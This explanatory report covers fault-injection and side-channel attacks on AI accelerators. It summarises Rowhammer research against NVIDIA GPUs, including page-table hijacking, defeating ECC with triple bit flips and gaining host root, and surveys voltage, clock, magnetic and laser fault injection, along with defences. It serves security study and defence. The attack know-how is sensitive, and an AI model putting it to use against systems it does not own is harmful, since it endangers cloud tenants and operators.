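# Fault injection and side-channel attacks on AI accelerators, and how to test them safely

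## How an AI accelerator is built and who could attack it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and the small neural processors in phones and cameras. Hardware attacks on these chips take two main forms. Fault injection means deliberately causing a chip or its memory to make an error. A side-channel attack extracts secrets from information that a computation leaks unintentionally, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions.

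Fault injection and side-channel attacks both predate AI accelerators. *SoK*, a survey of fault injection for newcomers (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), traces the subject to a 1975 paper on satellites whose circuits misfired when cosmic rays struck them. In 1997, other researchers showed theoretically that an attacker could break encryption by deliberately causing hardware errors.

A house's electricity supply illustrates the difference between the two forms of attack. Someone who cuts the power for a second can make a bedside clock restart at the wrong hour, but learns nothing about the household. This is an attack on integrity, the correctness of a result. Someone who reads the outside meter every few minutes can learn when the family gets up, cooks and goes on holiday, without changing anything in the house. This is an attack on confidentiality. Accelerators also produce telemetry, the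 readings a chip or server reports about itself, which is roughly like a meter that sends its figures over the network.

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a review led from MIT, explains why these weaknesses persist. Currents that vary with the data and memory cells that disturb their neighbours are properties of the circuits rather than mistakes in a particular design, so a vendor cannot simply remove them.

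### The path of one request

Before a chatbot answers any questions, its operator copies the model's weights, the numbers set during training, into the accelerator's memory, where they stay between requests.

The question arrives at the host, the ordinary computer that houses the accelerator. Software on the host's processor splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number), and the host's memory temporarily holds the prompt. Lee and colleagues point out that anyone with full control of the host could potentially read the prompt there without attacking the accelerator.

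The application then has to go through the driver, a privileged program on the host. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto paper on attacking GPU memory, describes how NVIDIA GPUs divide the work. The driver allocates accelerator memory, submits commands and moves data. A small processor on the card runs trusted firmware that manages the device, and a memory management unit translates the addresses that programs use. The customer's code runs with the lowest privilege.

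Next, the prompt crosses a link to the accelerator's memory. According to NVIDIA's July 2026 description of its Rubin GPU, the standard PCIe connection to the host carries up to 256 GB a second, while the accelerator's own memory delivers up to 22 TB a second, about 86 times as much. This is why operators keep the weights beside the chip. The same memory holds the KV cache, which stores what the model has computed about the tokens so far. *3.1 GPU Architecture*, a chapter by Baseten, which runs models for customers, advises leaving free memory equal to at least half the size of the weights for that cache.

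Weights and data move from memory through two levels of on-chip cache. All the processing units share the L2 cache, and each unit has a smaller L1 cache. Rubin has 224 of these units, each with four matrix units (Tensor Cores), for a total of 896. The matrix units multiply the prompt's numbers by the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate values, called activations, first appear in registers and shared memory next to the arithmetic units. Each small GPU program, or kernel, writes its activations to memory when it finishes, and the next kernel reads them.

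The chip generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch the weights and KV cache again. If an attacker flips a bit in a stored weight, the chip therefore reads the wrong value every time it uses that weight, until someone reloads the model. An arithmetic error happens once, though its effects can persist in the KV cache. Finally, the output tokens return to host memory, where software converts them to text.

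Data takes much the same route through a TPU. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the host streams data into an infeed queue, the chip stores it in its memory, and the results return through an outfeed queue. A TPU differs in its matrix unit, which is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers in recent versions. Each multiplier passes its result directly to the next, with no memory access until the matrix multiplication ends. This keeps partial sums inside the grid, whereas a GPU repeatedly reads and writes them in registers or shared memory.

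### Memory types and the barriers between programs

Graphics and workstation cards use GDDR memory, which sits in separate chips around the GPU on the board. The latest generation, GDDR7, includes error correction inside each memory chip and reports errors as they occur, according to JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards.

Data-centre accelerators use HBM, which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another in the same package as the processor. According to JEDEC, the current version, HBM4, has a 2,048-bit connection and transfers up to 2 TB a second. Placing the memory inside the package improves security because it leaves no exposed bus for an attacker to probe. Lee and colleagues note that some security analyses trust HBM as if it were part of the chip.

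LPDDR is low-power memory, usually used in phones and edge devices (devices that run a model locally, such as cameras or drones). The split between edge and data-centre memory is becoming less strict, since JEDEC (2026) plans to extend the newest version, LPDDR6, to some data-centre work.

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits so that memory can correct or detect a small number of flipped bits. Some ECC works automatically inside the memory chip, but on many cards the owner has to switch on a second, system-level kind, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains. On GDDR cards, system-level ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and capacity by 6%, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out such cards with it off by default. In August, OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, warned its members of an attack that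 defeats ECC by flipping several bits at once.

A page table translates a program's memory addresses into physical locations. Each program has its own page table, so none of the program's addresses lead to another program's data. On NVIDIA GPUs, the page tables are in the GPU's own memory, so a bit flip can corrupt a page table as well as the data it protects.

The IOMMU limits which parts of host memory a device can reach, but it does not check what the device writes there. Lin and colleagues exploited this by using a GPU they already controlled to corrupt data that the driver trusted, which let them take over the host with the IOMMU switched on.

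Several customers or programs can share one GPU. With time slicing, they take turns on the whole chip, and the page tables keep their data separate. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs run at the same time. It protects each program's memory, but the programs share caches and bandwidth, and a crash in one can affect the others.

Hardware partitions provide more separation. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU, splits one chip into up to seven instances, and NVIDIA (2021) lists separate cache banks, memory controllers and address buses for each. However, an operator can divide an instance into smaller parts that share memory. All the instances are also still on one physical GPU.

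### Four attackers

*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems that combine several AI models, ranks attackers by privilege, from remote users up to people with physical access to the hardware. Listing attackers by who they are in practice gives a slightly different list.

A co-tenant is another customer whose programs run on the same physical accelerator or server. This attacker must be able to run code but needs no special rights. Lin and colleagues started from an ordinary user program. Their route to the host also works on a single-user workstation, where the owner may have installed the malicious program. A customer who can only send prompts to a model is in a much weaker position.

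The data-centre insider works for the platform's owner or has stolen the access of someone who does. Insiders may control the driver and the hypervisor (the software that divides a server among customers), and some can open the rack. Cloud companies offer confidential computing to defend against insiders. It uses hardware isolation and encryption that are meant to protect a computation from the machine's owner, and it relies on attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it runs. NVIDIA warned that some Hopper GPUs could fail attestation after a repair that permanently turned off faulty memory channels, because the repair changed the measurements that attestation checks. An insider who obtained the signing key could produce a valid statement for a machine without these protections.

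Someone who holds an edge device has fewer machines to attack but can do far more to each one. Banerjee and colleagues rate physical access as the most powerful position for an attacker, and it is common at the edge because the device's owner often doesn't own the model. The holder can read out memory, try the debug ports, or disturb the power supply and observe the result. Liu and colleagues put the cheapest tools for disturbing voltage or clock signals at about $50.

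The nearby observer neither touches the accelerator nor runs code on it, and relies mainly on its emissions. This attacker's reach is the least certain of the four, because the usual instruments, as described in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), are near-field probes, which work close to the chip.

| Attacker | What they can reach | What they might want |
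|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant who runs code | Their own accelerator memory; caches, memory chips and processing time in common with the victim; telemetry open to ordinary users | Other customers' weights and prompts; wrong outputs from a victim's model; control of the host |
| Data-centre insider | Driver, hypervisor and full telemetry; with physical access, also boards, buses and power supplies | Weights and prompts that confidential computing should hide; attestation keys; wrong outputs. Many already control the host |
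| Holder of an edge device | The whole device for unlimited time: supply voltage, clock, memory, debug ports, the surface of the chip | Weights of the built-in model; wrong outputs; control of the device's host processor; any attestation keys in it |
| Observer nearby | Electromagnetic emissions, and possibly signals on a power line | The model's design or weights; traces of prompts |

These boundaries can shift. Measuring a chip's power use once required a probe, but Lee and colleagues cite attacks that did it through a software interface for power monitoring. Others used a sensing circuit on a shared FPGA, a chip that customers can reconfigure. Either method gives a remote customer some of the access that someone holding the device has. The review also covers hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits added during design or manufacture. Adding one requires access to the supply chain,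 which none of the four attackers has.

### Why an accelerator is not a smart card

Researchers developed much of this field on smart cards, the chips in bank cards and SIM cards. A smart card typically runs a published encryption algorithm with a 128-bit or 256-bit key, performing a few operations at a time. Accelerators differ in ways that mostly make attacks harder.

Parallelism is the most obvious obstacle for an attacker. Thousands of arithmetic units work at once on different inputs and weights, so a power or emissions probe picks up a mixture of their signals. Timing also reveals less than it does on some microcontrollers, where the time for a single operation depends on the input value. Lee and colleagues explain that dedicated accelerators use circuits that take a fixed number of cycles, which leaves the attacker with coarse facts such as the total time for a layer. Mohammadi and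 colleagues cite an exception, an attack on networks that save time by skipping multiplications by zero, which makes the run time depend on the data.

The two reviews seem to disagree about how regular these workloads are. Lee and colleagues describe a fixed, predetermined flow of data, while Mohammadi and colleagues describe irregular execution that makes measurements noisy. Much of the difference arises because the first review covers chips built only for running neural networks, while the second also covers GPUs, where compilers, schedulers and changing input sizes alter what runs and when.

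Closed designs also hinder attackers, because vendors publish little about how their chips schedule work or lay out memory. An attacker who does not know the schedule has trouble matching a signal to an operation. Lin and colleagues had to modify NVIDIA's driver to find the page tables. This protection weakens once one team works out such details and publishes them. Until then, it slows independent testers as much as attackers.

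A model's weights are also a much larger secret than a cryptographic key. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.12 trillion bits, more than four billion times as many as a 256-bit key. Copying all of them through a faint, noisy signal is rarely practical, so many attacks aim at the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). Size is less of an obstacle to stealing a prompt, because a few hundred words are much closer in size to a key than to a model.

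A model's size also offers little protection once memory isolation fails. Lin and colleagues corrupted a page table, gained access to all of the GPU's memory, and read a language model's weights directly instead of reconstructing them from power readings or timings.

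## Flipping bits in GPU memory with software

Rowhammer lets a co-tenant with no special rights change bits in memory that belongs to someone else by reading its own memory very quickly. The repeated accesses can flip bits in a nearby row of memory. Researchers first described the technique in 2014, on ordinary computer memory. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 applied it to NVIDIA graphics cards. The earliest reported eight flipped bits. The latest reported up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte and a takeover of the host computer with error correction switched on.

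### How reading one row changes another

GDDR, HBM and LPDDR are all forms of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, or cell. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. On the RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card that appears in all five papers, a row holds 2 KB and a bank has about 65,000 rows. To read even one byte, the memory has to open the whole row and copy it into a buffer shared by all the rows in the bank.

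Opening a row makes a little charge leak from the cells in neighbouring rows. A single opening is harmless, but thousands in quick succession can drain a cell so far that a stored 1 reads as 0. Some cells use a full charge to represent 0, so flips occur in both directions.

Cells also lose charge when nobody is hammering them, so the memory controller refreshes every row many times a second to restore the charge. A refresh also undoes the effect of hammering if the bit hasn't flipped yet, so the attacker has to open the aggressor rows (the ones next to the target) often enough within a single refresh period. The smallest number of openings that flips a bit is the Rowhammer threshold, and it has dropped as manufacturers have made cells smaller. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite thresholds of 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4.

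Memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR). Circuits inside the memory chip track the rows that programs open most often and give the neighbours of those rows an extra refresh. TRR's weakness is that its tracker has room for only a few rows. In 2020, researchers attacking DDR4 memory got past it by opening many decoy rows along with the aggressors, which filled the tracker so that the target row missed its extra refresh. Later attacks on CPU memory timed their accesses to match the refresh commands, so that the tracker repeatedly missed the same aggressors.

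### Why GPUs looked like harder targets

Graphics cards have had this kind of memory all along, but for a decade almost all Rowhammer research dealt with CPUs, partly because GPU memory latency is higher. A GPU program waits about 300 nanoseconds for data from memory, four to five times as long as a CPU program. A simple hammering loop on a GPU could open rows only about 100,000 times in 32 milliseconds, and it had to divide those openings among the aggressors and all the decoys, so each row fell well short of the threshold.

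The attacker also has less time between refreshes. CPU memory refreshes each row every 32 to 64 milliseconds, but Lin and colleagues measured a refresh period of about 23 milliseconds on the A6000.

The last obstacle was that an attacker needs to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows of the same bank, and NVIDIA does not publish this mapping. Its software also hides physical addresses, even from privileged users. Researchers who study CPU memory can often get around this by putting memory chips on a test board that gives them direct control, but no open test board existed for GDDR6.

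GPUHammer recovered the memory layout by timing reads. A bank can have only one row open at a time, so reading from two rows of the same bank takes longer than reading from two different banks. The first measurements did not distinguish the two cases reliably because some memory chips are farther from the processor and respond more slowly. Comparing only addresses with similar basic delays made the difference clear. Mapping one bank took about four hours. The map remained valid after a restart because the driver puts large allocations in the same physical place each time.

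The team solved the latency problem by using the GPU's ability to run thousands of threads at once. Many threads reading in parallel opened rows almost seven times as fast as a single thread, close to the memory's limit. The team then synchronized these threads with the refresh commands, as the CPU attacks had done.

### GPUHammer: eight flips and five damaged models

Lin and colleagues hammered four banks on each of three cards with ECC off: an A6000, a rented A100 with HBM2e memory and a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6. Each bank took about 30 hours. The A6000 produced eight flips, with at least one in every bank, and the other two cards produced none. The lowest threshold on the A6000 was about 12,300 openings, close to the figure for DDR4, so its memory was not unusually resistant to hammering, and the main difficulty had been reaching the necessary rate.

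The team next tested whether so few flips could do damage. In their scenario, the attacker and victim share one GPU through time slicing. The attacker finds a weak cell in its own memory and frees the piece that contains it. A memory manager popular in machine learning reuses freed memory immediately, so the victim's model loads into that piece. The attacker then hammers the adjacent rows, which it still holds.

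The team attacked five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each model and each of four flips, they made up to 50 attempts, moving the model a random distance in memory each time, and reported the worst outcome. Two of the flips cut accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1% or less because they hit a bit that sets the scale of a weight. The other two changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. With one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough, on average, to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The attack achieved little against 32-bit weights because none of the eight flips hit the bit that matters most.

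All eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC corrects. Enabling ECC slowed machine-learning workloads on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. NVIDIA published a security notice in July 2025 that recommended enabling ECC. The notice indicated that four GPU generations, from Ampere (which includes the A6000) to Blackwell, might be vulnerable, although researchers had so far shown flips on only one card.

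### From corrupted data to corrupted page tables

GPUHammer could corrupt another program's data, but the attacker could not read that data or choose what to write. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, started from those limits. It appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, alongside *GeForge* and the Toronto group's *GPUBreach*, and all three papers describe attacks on page tables.

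Each entry in a page table contains the number of a physical page. If one bit of that number flips, the program's address leads to a different page, a fixed distance away. In GPUBreach, that distance ranged from 16 MB to 32 GB for the usable flips. Usually the new page is empty or holds ordinary data, which doesn't help the attacker much. But if it contains another of the attacker's own page tables, the attacker's program can edit that table like ordinary data and write entries that lead to any location in the GPU's memory.

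The attacker therefore has to get one page table onto a weak cell and another where the altered entry will point. NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables away from user data, which should prevent this. According to *GPU Memory Exploits*, the website for GDDRHammer and GeForge, the GDDRHammer team found a way to break that separation through NVIDIA's default memory allocator. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues discovered that the driver reserves a limited area for page tables and, when that area is full, puts new tables in the same pool as user data. Filling the reserved area in the obvious way would take about 256 GB of allocations, more than any of these cards holds, but the team found a method that needs only 1 GB. They detected each new table by timing, because creating one on a full card forces other data out to the host and causes a measurable delay.

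GDDRHammer and GeForge differ mainly in which table they corrupt. The two teams told The Hacker News (2026) that GDDRHammer alters the last-level page table, while GeForge alters the directory one level above it. Both attacks give the attacker control of address translation.

This control extends beyond the card, because a GPU page-table entry can also refer to the host's memory. If the IOMMU is off, the attacker can read and write all of that memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge both relied on the IOMMU being off, so Tom's Hardware misstated the condition when it described GeForge as working "even when" the IOMMU is disabled. The IOMMU is commonly off on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, so the condition is less restrictive than it sounds.

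GPUBreach succeeded with the IOMMU on by corrupting data that the driver trusts. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver reads a value from a buffer it shares with the GPU without checking it. They made one such value too large, which caused the driver to copy data past the end of a buffer and overwrite its own pointers. They could then write to an address of their choice in the operating system's kernel and become root, the user with full control of a Linux machine. The attack assumes that another leak has already revealed where the kernel keeps its data. Afterward, the GPU needs a reset, but the host continues to run.

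| Attack | Cards | Flips found | Did the IOMMU have to be off? | Control gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000, A100, laptop RTX 3080 | 8 in four banks of the A6000; none on the others | Not relevant, as the attack stays on the GPU | Could damage another program's data |
| GDDRHammer | 25 cards with GDDR6 | 94.8 per bank on the A6000 | Yes | Read and write access to GPU and host memory |
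| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 1,171 on the 3060 and 202 on the A6000, by press accounts; 2.2 per bank on the A6000 | Yes | Read and write access to GPU and host memory |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 34 in six banks | No | Read and write access to GPU memory, then root on the host |

The GeForge counts need some care because sources have credited them to more than one team. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, and Tom's Hardware both credit the 1,171 and 202 flips to GeForge. This fits the *GeForge slides* by Wan, Guo and colleagues, which list flips on the RTX 3060 among the team's main contributions. The per-bank rates in the table come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which takes them from the original papers. A rate of 2.2 flips per bank would give 202 flips if the GeForge team hammered roughly 90 banks.

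GPUBreach also gives the most detailed account of what an attacker can do with this access. Finding the weak cells took about three hours of hammering for each usable flip, and only 9 of the 34 flips were usable. Taking over GPU memory then took 17 seconds on average. Lin and colleagues went on to steal private keys from an NVIDIA encryption library. They succeeded in only 44 of 1,000 key exchanges because each key stays in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds. In another test, they changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library. The accuracy of the same five image classifiers fell to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the attack, because the weights were intact.

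The step from GPU to host does not depend on a particular card. The team repeated it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, using simulated flips because neither card produced real ones. To attack other hardware, an attacker must still find real flips, but can then exploit the same driver weakness.

### GPUThor: many more flips

Even GDDRHammer's 94.8 flips per bank amounted to only about 758 per gigabyte, while the best attacks on CPU memory had reached 550,000 per gigabyte on DDR4. As long as flips on GPUs were this sparse, two almost never fell close enough together to exceed what ECC could correct, and all four attacks failed when ECC was on.

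In GPUThor, published in August 2026 and due to appear at the ACM CCS conference in November, Lin and colleagues traced this gap to earlier GPU attacks opening decoys as often as aggressors, which used most of each refresh period on decoys. CPU attackers had long opened aggressors more often than decoys, but this approach had failed on GPUs because the hardware merges repeated requests for the same row to save bandwidth, and merged requests open the row only once. The Toronto team worked out which requests the hardware leaves separate. They also found that TRR on these cards intervenes far less often than earlier researchers had assumed, so they could hammer for longer without interruption. Together, these findings let them open each aggressor 6.6 times as often as in GPUHammer.

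They compared the old and new methods on four Ampere cards, hammering four banks of each for 24 hours per bank with ECC off.

| Card | Flips, GPUHammer's method | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB | Double flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 |

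The figures per gigabyte are projections from four banks, which make up a quarter to half a gigabyte depending on the card. The researchers' claim of up to 23,500 times more flips, which CyberInsider (2026) and others repeated, compares GPUThor on the A5000, the weakest card, with the original GPUHammer result on the A6000. When both are measured on the same card, the improvement ranges from 143 times on the A5000 to 2,602 times on the A6000.

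With GPUHammer's method, a page-table attack on the A6000 took almost 22 hours, nearly all of it spent looking for a usable flip. GPUThor reduced this to about a minute, with similar times on the other three cards.

### How three errors can look like one

ECC on these cards uses SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection). The memory stores several check bits with each block of data, and each check bit records whether a particular group of bits in the block contains an odd or even number of 1s. The groups overlap so that every position in the block has its own combination of checks. If one bit flips, the failed checks give its position in binary, and the circuit flips it back. Another check covers the whole block and shows whether the number of flips is odd or even.

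A small code with seven numbered positions can show where this fails. If bit 5 flips, the failed checks give the number 5, the overall check shows an odd number of flips, and the circuit corrects the bit.

Now suppose bits 3 and 5 both flip. Their positions in binary are 011 and 101. The two flips cancel out in any check that covers both bits, so the failed checks give 110, or 6. But the overall check shows an even number of flips, which a single error cannot produce, so the circuit reports an uncorrectable error.

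If bits 1, 3 and 5 all flip, the failed checks give 111, which is 7 in binary, and the overall check shows an odd number of flips. A single flip of bit 7 would give the same result, so the circuit flips bit 7, which was correct, and records a successful repair. The program receives a block with four wrong bits and no warning.

NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, so Lin and colleagues inferred it from the errors they caused. They concluded that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. A textbook SECDED code needs nine check bits for that much data, not eight, so the real design probably differs in some detail. Still, the card responded to three flips as the theory predicts. It logged a corrected error and flipped a fourth bit, whose position depended only on the positions of the other three.

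### What happened with ECC switched on

Lin and colleagues could run this test only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud whose operator did not let customers enable ECC. In about a day of hammering per bank, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent three-flip corruption across the A6000's four banks.

An uncorrectable error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. At the observed rate of about one error an hour, and with a typical data-centre recovery time of 0.3 hours, the attacker would keep the machine out of service about 23% of the time. The team estimated that an A5000 would crash every 20 minutes but could not check this.

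After each error, the card also permanently replaces the affected row with one of the eight spares in its bank. The ninth error in a bank sets a flag that makes the card eligible for return as defective. Reaching that point took less than 18 hours on the A6000. A dishonest owner could cause these errors deliberately to get a free replacement.

Accounts of what else the team achieved differ widely. Enoch Root (2026), in the Kaspersky blog post *GPUThor*, called the attack partially effective and largely theoretical. A summary of that post, OffSeq's *GPUThor* (2026), added that nobody had demonstrated code execution. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* instead reported that an ordinary program could gain root privileges on all four cards with ECC on.

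Lin and colleagues demonstrated root access to the host with ECC on, but only on the A6000, where they showed two separate routes to the host. On the other three cards, they took over page tables with ECC off.

One route used the silent corruption. Because the card detected no error, the attacker's program kept running, and the team could reuse the GPUBreach method to take over the host with the IOMMU on. The other route used double flips. ECC detects these, but the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to shut the programs down, and the GPU keeps using the corrupted page table until then. The attack needs less than one millisecond. Those 10 milliseconds are too short for the GPUBreach method, so this route works only with the IOMMU off, and it again assumes the attacker already knows a kernel address. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were suitable.

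Both routes are slow to set up. An attacker who hammers until double flips appear will crash the card and use up its spare rows. The team instead spent four days locating the weak cells one at a time, without letting two flip together. The attack itself then took less than two minutes. The experiment also assumed that the attacker had sole use of the card, as on a workstation. The attack works, so "largely theoretical" understates it, but the only evidence for the version that bypasses the IOMMU is a single triple flip in one card.

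### Memories that showed no flips

All published flips on these cards come from GDDR6, but some GDDR6 cards showed none when tested. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on other rented cards, testing one gigabyte of memory on each. They found no flips on an A30 with HBM2, on an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, or on GDDR6 cards of the newer Ada generation. They also found none on two Ampere models, the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, so a GPU's generation alone doesn't predict whether a test will find flips. The evidence for HBM2e comes from GPUHammer, which found no flips on an A100. Neither paper tested a card with GDDR7, so the lack of reported flips there doesn't show that GDDR7 is resistant.

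A test may find no bit flips for several reasons. The memory may have a higher threshold, or a better version of TRR that these access patterns don't get around. Some GDDR6X chips also support refresh management, a newer defence in which the memory controller counts row openings and gives the chip extra time to refresh vulnerable rows. HBM2e has error correction built into the memory chips, which can hide single flips from tests run from outside the chip.

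HBM is not inherently immune to Rowhammer. GPUHammer notes that researchers flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a test board after about 20,000 openings, less than twice the A6000's threshold. GPUBreach stated that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on a GPU with HBM, and three months later GPUThor found no bit flips on an A30, which uses HBM. Since most data-centre accelerators use HBM, this is the largest gap in the evidence. The test-board result suggests that some combination of TRR, built-in correction and the difficulty of hammering fast enough protects these GPUs. Researchers have overcome all three on other memories.

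Partitioning may help too. Attacker and victim share no memory bank under Multi-Instance GPU, or under confidential computing, which assigns whole GPUs to one customer. That rules out GPUHammer's attack on a neighbour's model, but not a page-table attack, in which the attacker corrupts its own tables. GPUBreach lists the risk in both settings as unknown.

### What remains of the advice to enable ECC

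NVIDIA has expanded its guidance as researchers have reported new attacks. In 2025 it mainly recommended ECC. When the GPUBreach team reported their findings, NVIDIA said it might update its notice. The team told The Hacker News that more than two flips could defeat ECC, as had already happened on DDR4 and DDR5. Within months, GPUThor confirmed that ECC could be defeated on NVIDIA GPUs too. NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* summarises the current advice as keeping ECC on, enabling the IOMMU, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted workloads.

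ECC is still worth enabling on a card that runs other people's code. It stops the four earlier attacks as published. On the A6000, it lengthened GPUThor's preparation from about a minute to four days, and it turns careless attempts into crashes that an operator will notice. Enabling the IOMMU as well blocks the double-flip route to the host. With both on, the only demonstrated route needs a triple flip. The team found just one triple flip on the A6000, but they searched only four of the card's 384 banks. A patient attacker would probably find more, although one event is a poor basis for an estimate.

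Monitoring has clearer weaknesses. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a good sign of hammering, but Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Row replacements are another warning sign, but silent corruptions don't trigger them. Ordinary users can also read the counter, so an attacker could in principle use it to learn when hammering has worked. The team found it too slow for that and instead timed their own programs, which ran about three milliseconds longer when the card corrected an error.

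Server GPUs from the A100 onward can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that hit it, so one customer can no longer crash other customers' programs this way. This does not protect against triple bit flips, which the card doesn't detect as errors.

Restricting untrusted workloads would stop all five attacks, but companies that rent out GPUs have to run their customers' code. The most useful changes for them would be in the driver, which NVIDIA can update on cards already in service. GPUBreach proposes keeping page tables in a separate region far from user data, and checking every value that the driver reads from the GPU. The first change would make page tables much harder to hammer, and the second would block the attack's route past the IOMMU. Preventing the flips themselves requires new hardware, such as memory that counts how often each row is opened. Designers have developed such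 schemes mainly for CPU memory, and it is still unknown how much they would reduce a GPU's speed and memory capacity.

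## Faults caused by voltage, clock, electromagnetic and laser disturbance

Rowhammer requires only the ability to run code, but it causes errors only in memory. Attackers with physical access to a chip, or control of the software that sets its voltage and clock speed, can also make its circuits compute wrongly. The four main methods are briefly dropping the supply voltage, disturbing the clock, sending a magnetic pulse into the chip (electromagnetic fault injection, or EMFI) and shining a laser on the silicon. Researchers have tried all four on neural networks, mostly running on microcontrollers and other small devices.

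### Why a late signal causes an error

A clock sets the pace of a digital chip. At each tick, storage elements called flip-flops capture the values at their inputs and hold them until the next tick. In between, signals travel from one set of flip-flops through logic gates to the next set. A new value has to arrive slightly before the tick and stay steady, and this short interval is the setup time. Every path on the chip must therefore satisfy one condition:

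**clock period > path delay + setup time**

Suppose a chip has a clock period of 1,000 picoseconds. Its slowest path takes 900 picoseconds, and its flip-flops need a setup time of 50 picoseconds. The path delay and setup time total 950 picoseconds, so the chip works with 50 picoseconds to spare.

A voltage dip breaks the condition because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, which increases the path delay. *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual approximation that delay is proportional to V / (V − Vt)^a, where V is the supply voltage, Vt is the voltage at which a transistor switches on, and a is a constant between 1 and 2. If V is 1 volt, Vt is 0.3 volts and a is 1.5, a 10% dip in voltage makes the path about 13% slower. The signal now takes 1,021 picoseconds, or 1,071 with the setup time, which is more than the clock allows.

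A clock glitch shortens the clock period without changing the path delay. If one tick comes 100 picoseconds early, a signal that needs 950 picoseconds to arrive has only 900. Voltage and clock glitches violate the same timing condition, so they should cause the same errors, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which they did.

If data reaches a flip-flop too late, the flip-flop may keep its old value, or it may get stuck briefly between 0 and 1 and then settle on either. This is one reason the same glitch can give different results on different attempts. The slowest paths fail first, so a slight disturbance may change only a few bits. Omidi and colleagues model the chance of an error as rising exponentially as the timing margin shrinks, which leaves the attacker a narrow range of disturbance strengths between no effect and a crash.

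### Magnetic pulses and laser light

In electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI), the attacker sends a brief current through a small coil held just above the chip. The changing magnetic field induces currents in the wiring below and disturbs the voltage there. Researchers have two explanations for the resulting errors. The pulse may delay signals, as a voltage dip does, or it may upset a flip-flop as it captures a value. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that both can happen in one attack.

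A laser acts directly on the transistors. Its light frees electric charge in the silicon, and the resulting current can flip a stored bit even when every signal arrives on time. Researchers have used lasers to change single bits in chips with features as small as 45 nanometres, though with some limitations at that size. Current accelerators have much smaller transistors, so a laser spot of the same size would cover many more of them.

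The methods also differ in how much preparation they require. Invasive attacks take time and money because they involve work such as removing the chip's packaging, while non-invasive attacks are cheaper but less precise, according to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a study of faults in a security-focused processor design. Most of the costs in the table below come from the survey by Liu and colleagues. The lower figure for EMFI comes from *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on magnetic-pulse attacks against NVIDIA's Jetson edge computers. The paper confirms that a cheap open-source pulse generator also caused faults on one of these devices.

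| Method | Equipment cost | Precision | Invasiveness | Risk to the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | $50 to $600 | Good timing, but affects the whole chip or a whole supply line | Access to the power supply; sometimes changes to the board | Crashes; too high a voltage can damage circuits |
| Clock glitch | $50 to $600 | Very good timing and highly repeatable, but affects everything on that clock | Access to the clock signal, which many chips generate internally | Mostly crashes |
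| Magnetic pulse | Under $1,000 to over $10,000 | Affects a small area, but rarely a single chosen bit | No electrical contact; the attacker may have to remove a heatsink or case | Crashes, overheating without the heatsink, and damage from strong pulses |
| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | Down to a single bit on older chips | The attacker must expose the silicon | Opening the package can destroy the chip |

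Electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) is the most practical of the four methods for testing a finished edge device, because the tester can target a chosen part of the chip without opening it. Clock glitching suits FPGAs, where the researcher designs the circuit. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) object in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* that the clock attacks on FPGA accelerators assume an attacker who knows the hardware design and can alter the internal clock, and that few real attackers could do this.

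### Faults caused through the chip's own power controls

Processors and GPUs constantly adjust their voltage and clock speed to save power, and software can influence both. Software that can set the voltage too low for the current clock speed can break the timing condition without laboratory equipment. *CLKscrew* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) used these controls to infer encryption keys from a program in TrustZone, a protected area of Arm processors.

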